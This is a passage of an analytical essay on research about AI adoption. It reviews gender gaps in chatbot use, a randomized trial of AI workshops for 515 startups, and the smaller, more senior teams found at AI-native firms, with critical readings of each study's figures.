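OpenAI's data show the largest change. Aaron Chatterji, now the company's chief economist, worked with Koning on the Indian advice experiment and the study of A/B testing. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. Among users whose names could be classified, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

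Names are a rough guide to gender, and the study left out business accounts and users whose names the researchers couldn't classify. Estimates of the earlier gap also differ: Similarweb put women's average share of users up to May 2024 at 42%, while a World Bank report cited by Carvajal and colleagues put it at 33%. But misclassified names are unlikely to explain a rise of 15 points within one dataset, unless the mix of countries and names changed a great deal.

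The OpenAI study covers only ChatGPT and counts users, whether they send one message or hundreds. A survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, reported in Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), covers more chatbots and also asks about frequency:

| US adults who … | Men | Women | Gap in points | Women less likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever used a chatbot, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 | 28% |
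| Ever use a chatbot, 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 | 6% |
| Use a chatbot daily, 2026 | 27% | 20% | 7 | 26% |
| Ever use ChatGPT, 2026 | 44% | 44% | 0 | 0% |
| Ever use Gemini, 2026 | 29% | 20% | 9 | 31% |
| Ever use Claude, 2026 | 9% | 4% | 5 | 56% |

Pew changed the wording of its question between 2024 and 2026, so the first two rows are not perfectly comparable. Still, the gap in ever using a chatbot has almost disappeared, while the relative gap in daily use is about as large as the gap in ever using one was in 2024. The equal figures for men and women on ChatGPT match OpenAI's finding. But more men than women use several rival products, so data from ChatGPT alone would make use look more equal than it is.

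The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) used US desktop browsing records and found no statistically significant difference in whether men and women had ever used AI. Among those who had, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9%. But in the same report's survey of more than 5,000 adults, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI. Some of the gap in surveys may therefore come from how people report their own use, though the desktop records don't include phone use.

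Men and women also use AI for somewhat different purposes. In OpenAI's data, users with feminine names leaned towards writing and practical guidance, while those with masculine names leaned towards technical help and multimedia, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Pew found that 40% of employed men and 35% of employed women used chatbots for tasks at work, while women were slightly more likely to seek emotional support from them.

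Evidence from outside the United States is less encouraging. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that women in Italy were at a disadvantage in both whether and how they used generative AI, even after statistical controls. The gap in adoption was much larger among older people. *From Exposure to Adoption* cites newer cross-national research that found substantially smaller gender differences by late 2025, and leaves open whether the European gap was a delay or something more lasting.

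Cranney, Delecourt and Koning expect familiarity to narrow the gap further, but argue that social and organisational barriers will prevent it from closing on its own. Their web-traffic data for the ten most-visited AI tools show women spending less time on them, with the difference growing for the most advanced products. The US surveys support them on frequency of use, but fit less well with the idea that the gap in adoption has stalled. However, the gap could easily stall across a sample of more than 100 countries while narrowing in one country.

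## How startups use AI and how they are staffed

In Kenya and in the research on women's use of AI, access to a tool did not determine who used it or gained from it. Koning's two 2026 working papers examine this pattern among technology startups, whose founders can easily get the tools. For *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Koning ran a field experiment with 515 startups. Those that learned how other firms had reorganized around AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as a control group with the same tools. The experiment supports a causal claim, though the revenue result depends on a small number of firms. In *AI-Native Firms* (2026), Kim and Koning compared existing startups and found that those built around AI had smaller teams and a lower share of entry-level workers, but this comparison can't show that AI caused the differences.

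### The mapping problem

The researchers say firms are held back by the mapping problem, the difficulty of finding out where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. A founder can try AI on almost anything, so the best uses are hard to spot, and most people begin with whatever task is in front of them, such as drafting emails.

Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, shows why this may do little for the firm. Suppose a job has ten steps of equal length and AI halves the time that one of them takes:

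new time = 9 × 10% + 5% = 95% of the old time

The worker is twice as fast at one step, but the whole job is only 5% faster. On an assembly line, where all the steps run at once, speeding up any step except the slowest adds nothing to output.

Larger gains require changing a whole chain of steps. One of the trial's teaching cases was FazeShift, a startup that automates the collection of unpaid invoices. The usual process has eight steps, and clerks move information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift used AI for the entire sequence and left the exceptions to people.

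### Same tools, different workshops

The trial took place in autumn 2025 within the AI Founder Sprint, an online accelerator run by INSEAD. About a quarter of the founders came from each of Africa, Asia, the Americas and Europe, Koning said in EO's *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money*, a video interview. The median team had four people. Just over half of the startups had customers and about a third had revenue, according to Buteau in *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*.

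A computer randomly assigned startups to treatment or control within sets matched on continent, progress so far and previous AI use. The final sample had 255 treated startups and 260 controls. Every startup received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and software, three hours of technical training a week and a chance to pitch to investors. The groups differed mainly in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. Control founders studied standard startup methods, such as defining an ideal customer and testing ideas. Treated founders studied firms that had reorganized around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after the change. At Ryz Labs, for example, a founder has several AI tools build the same product in different ways, tests the best version with a user and rebuilds it during the call.

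Both groups had the same tools and training, so a difference in results should come from the workshops. According to the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the workshops taught founders where to use AI and explicitly encouraged them to apply it across their firms. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of knowing where to use AI from the effect of being keener to use it. The control group spent the same hour on ordinary startup teaching, so the trial measures the advantage of one curriculum over another.

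### Results and what the researchers had registered

The researchers registered the trial on 9 September 2025, the day it began, with three primary outcomes: the number of AI use cases, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. The index combined whether a startup had launched a product, had customers, had revenue and had raised investment.

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with control | Status in the registration |
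|---|---|---|
| AI use cases | 8.8 against 6.1, or 44% more | Primary |
| Had launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely | Part of a primary index |
| Had paying customers | 11 points, or 18%, more likely | Part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much | Secondary |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less, or about $220,000 | Secondary |
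| Demand for labor | No change | Secondary |

The workshops' clearest effect was that founders reported more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for writing and research. The additional tasks were almost all internal work, such as building products and financial models, rather than sales calls or investor meetings. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup with no technical hires that built an AI system to check compliance and price bids. The startup went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks.

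The most striking figures, for revenue and capital, are secondary outcomes, though the researchers registered them in advance. The paper is dated March 2026, which was too early for the survival result, because the workshops were due to end in mid-October and the six months after them ran into April.

The figures for capital and labor are based on how much founders expected to raise and which roles they expected to fill. Treated founders may have wanted less money because AI had made growth cheaper, as the researchers suggest. But one of the teaching cases, Ranger, was about a startup that sold software testing as a manual service from the first day, automated the routine parts and put off raising capital until the end, and some founders may have copied that plan.

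Dropout is harder to judge than the reported attrition rate of 1.6% suggests. When the researchers registered the trial, 585 ventures had enrolled. The final sample had 70 fewer, a loss of 12%, so the 1.6% must be measured from a later count. To stay in the sample, a startup had to file at least one weekly progress report after the start, according to Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a newsletter commentary that its author drafted with AI. The two final groups are almost equal in size, which is reassuring, but different kinds of startup could have left each one.

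### A large average gain from a few firms

The abstract of *Mapping AI into Production* gives no confidence intervals. They matter most for revenue, where the gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. An invented example shows how such gains can double an average without affecting most firms. Suppose each group has 100 firms, and 90 of them earn $1,000. The other ten earn $10,000 each in the control group and $27,100 each in the treatment group:

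control mean = (90 × $1,000 + 10 × $10,000) ÷ 100 = $1,900

treatment mean = (90 × $1,000 + 10 × $27,100) ÷ 100 = $3,610

The treatment group's mean is 1.9 times the control group's, yet the typical firm earns $1,000 in either group. In the actual trial, the top tenth of each group is about 26 startups, so a few unusually large contracts could change the estimate substantially.

This is consistent with one of the paper's charts, which, as Thinking Aides noticed, shows that 46.6% of startups in the treatment group had any revenue, compared with 48.1% in the control group. If so, the extra revenue came from startups that earned more, since the share with revenue was no higher. The chart is hard to reconcile with the 11-point gain in paying customers. Founders may have counted customers who had signed up but not yet paid, since more startups reported customers than revenue at the outset too.

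Gains at the 90th percentile come from comparing the best results in each group at the end of the trial. A startup with no revenue in September could be among the top performers by December, so these gains don't show that firms which began ahead gained more. Testing that requires dividing the startups by their position before the trial, as in the Kenya study.

In the startup trial, that comparison showed no larger gains for startups that had made more progress at the start or had technically trained founders. The only difference was that the effect on having customers was 19.6 points larger among startups that began with none, partly because a startup that already has customers can't acquire its first.

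The researchers reason that stronger firms would have gained more if general business skill were the obstacle, so the obstacle must be knowing where to look. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. A sample of 515 allows only a weak test of differences between subgroups, and a score based on product, revenue and investment is a crude measure of skill. All these founders had also joined an accelerator, so they probably varied less than the Kenyan shopkeepers did.

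In the EO interview, Koning predicted that people who are "already pretty good", with sound judgment and probably a stronger technical background, would gain the most from building new businesses with AI. The Kenya results support part of this prediction, but the startup trial found no such advantage for technical founders. Koning also rounded up some of the trial's results to about 20% more work done each week and $250,000 less capital.

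### Self-reported uses and unmeasured quality

Most of the data come from founders' weekly reports. Two reviewers independently checked each AI use case for validity and repetition, and a third settled disagreements. These checks limit padding, but treated founders spent an hour a week learning to recognise uses of AI, so they may have listed some that control founders also had and didn't think to mention. At least one of the uses counted, drafting an application to an accelerator, has little to do with running a business.

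Thinking Aides raises a more serious objection, that the researchers counted completed tasks but not errors. One startup replaced a part-time designer with AI, and another had an AI agent plan the steps of a clinical trial, where misreading a regulation could be very expensive. Revenue is some check on quality, because customers are unlikely to pay for useless work, but ten weeks is too short to reveal many mistakes.

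The researchers also estimated that each additional use case raised revenue by 26%. This is largely the main result in another form. Treated startups had 2.7 more use cases, and 26% growth compounded 2.7 times gives almost the same total:

1.26^2.7 ≈ 1.9

The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of use cases. A founder who followed Ranger's example and began selling earlier would break that assumption.

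Despite these doubts, the trial is better evidence than Koning's earlier study of A/B testing, in which startups chose whether to adopt the tool. It gives good reason to think that showing founders examples of reorganized firms changes how they use AI. The size of the financial benefit is much less certain, and the result may not carry over to large companies, where a founder can't redesign the work so quickly.

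### Smaller and more senior teams

The trial changed how founders worked over a few weeks, whereas *AI-Native Firms* is about companies that have had AI at their centre for longer. Kim and Koning define an AI-native firm as one built around AI capabilities, which can shape how its people work and what it sells.

In *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, Buteau and colleagues study two samples of startups. The first consists of 2,891 startups that went through Y Combinator, a prominent American accelerator, between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 990 described themselves as AI startups in their public tags. The second covers tens of thousands of US startups in PitchBook, a database of private investments, whose first financing closed in the same years. For this sample, the researchers trained a model to recognise AI startups from company descriptions. They linked both samples to workforce records from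 January 2025.

Tags and descriptions mainly show what a company sells. They show little about how its staff work, which is half of the definition. A startup may also adopt an AI tag to attract investors.

HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that AI startups from Y Combinator had about 13 workers on average, compared with 42 at other Y Combinator startups. Most of that gap reflects other differences between the companies. When Kim and Koning compared startups in the same industry and cohort, AI startups were 25% smaller in the Y Combinator sample and 12% smaller in PitchBook.

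The mix of staff differed as well, and some news reports confused shares of the workforce with numbers of people. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* said these firms employ 13% more engineers. In fact engineers make up a 13% larger share of a team that is 25% smaller, which implies fewer engineers:

0.75 × 1.13 = 0.85, or about 15% fewer

The same rough calculation works for the other groups:

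| Staff at AI-native firms | Share of workforce | Implied number per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 13% higher | About 15% fewer |
| Senior workers | About 20% higher | About 10% fewer |
| Entry-level workers | About 15% lower | About 36% fewer |
| Managers | About 15% lower | About 36% fewer |

Burleigh (2026) wrote in *Tech used to be a mecca for young talent* that AI-native firms employ around 15% fewer entry-level workers, which probably understates the difference. AI-native firms also had about half a level less hierarchy on a seven-level seniority scale. Their staff were more often male, based in Silicon Valley, and from prestigious universities and employers.

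Investors valued the two kinds of startup about equally. Kim and Koning take this to imply that AI-native firms create more value per employee, though INSEAD's summary of *AI-Native Firms* uses the more careful word "suggesting". If two companies have the same valuation and one has 25% fewer staff, its valuation per employee is a third higher (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33), whatever either company produces. Valuations also depend on what investors expect in the future. Investors were enthusiastic about AI in these years, and AI-native firms' valuation per employee would fall if that enthusiasm faded.

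### Using AI at work and selling it

Kim and Koning propose two ways AI could lead to smaller teams. In the process channel, employees use AI to do their work faster. In the product channel, the company builds AI into what it sells, so the software does work for the customer that staff would otherwise do. Their main example of the product channel is Gamma, which makes presentation software. Gamma's customers make slides directly with the software, so about 30 employees can serve millions of users. A design agency, by comparison, needs people for every new client, even if all its staff use AI.

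To measure startups' use of AI in their own work, the researchers checked whether job advertisements named tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. AI startups named these tools 2.6 times as often as other startups, but naming them didn't predict a smaller team. Building AI into the product predicted a team about ten workers smaller. The gap was widest in service industries such as healthcare and media, where AI-native firms had about 30% of the staff of comparable firms.

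This is reasonable evidence that the product matters, but it doesn't rule out the process channel. Many companies use ChatGPT without mentioning it in a job advertisement, and a startup that needs few people may not advertise at all. Job advertisements are therefore an inaccurate measure of AI use, which tends to make a real relationship look weak. The trial gives some independent support for the product explanation, because treated founders got more done without planning to hire fewer people.

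None of these comparisons shows that AI caused the differences in staffing, because founders chose whether to build an AI company. An experienced engineer in Silicon Valley may be more likely to start one, and may also prefer a small team of senior former colleagues in any business. Comparing startups in the same industry and cohort doesn't account for that difference between founders. HRD notes that Kim and Koning describe the findings as correlational.

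Abhinav Gupta and colleagues come closer to a causal test in a study of nearly 95,000 US startups, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*. They studied companies founded before ChatGPT and used its release as a natural experiment. These founders could not have chosen their business with ChatGPT in mind, which removes one of the main objections to the comparison of AI-native firms. They also found startups raising money and reaching milestones with fewer workers.

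The staffing records in *AI-Native Firms* are also from January 2025, before much more capable coding agents arrived. In a post also titled *AI-Native Firms*, the economics blog Marginal Revolution called the paper "very important work" and made the same point about its date.

### Entry-level jobs

Kim and Koning note that the low share of junior staff is surprising, because in many experiments AI helped less experienced workers most. The two findings are compatible because AI can make a junior support agent better at the job, but a company that uses AI to answer customers directly has no reason to hire one.

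Koning describes this change as an opportunity for founders. In the EO interview, Koning said that before generative AI, Gamma would have needed tens of thousands of graphic designers or more, and that it can now "scale with compute rather than head count". Koning advised founders to find places where AI can work with the customer without involving the team. Koning expects people to keep the work where they add something to the models or think differently from them, and sees deciding who does what as a new source of competitive advantage. Beginners then face the problem of how to acquire that kind of judgment when companies hire fewer people to learn on the job.

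Payroll data suggest that the decline in junior work extends well beyond startups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The result held when they excluded technology firms.

Kim and Koning caution that smaller companies don't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall. If each firm employs 25% fewer people, a third more firms would keep total employment the same. Keeping the number of entry-level jobs the same would take about 57% more firms, because each firm has about 36% fewer of those jobs.

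Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found that new firms are appearing faster, with 20% more startup formation in industries more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones, including in regions with little venture capital. The new firms were smaller, but employment and wages in the more exposed industries grew on balance, and some of the new jobs were in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is the best evidence against reading *AI-Native Firms* as a forecast of mass job loss, although total employment can grow while entry-level openings shrink.
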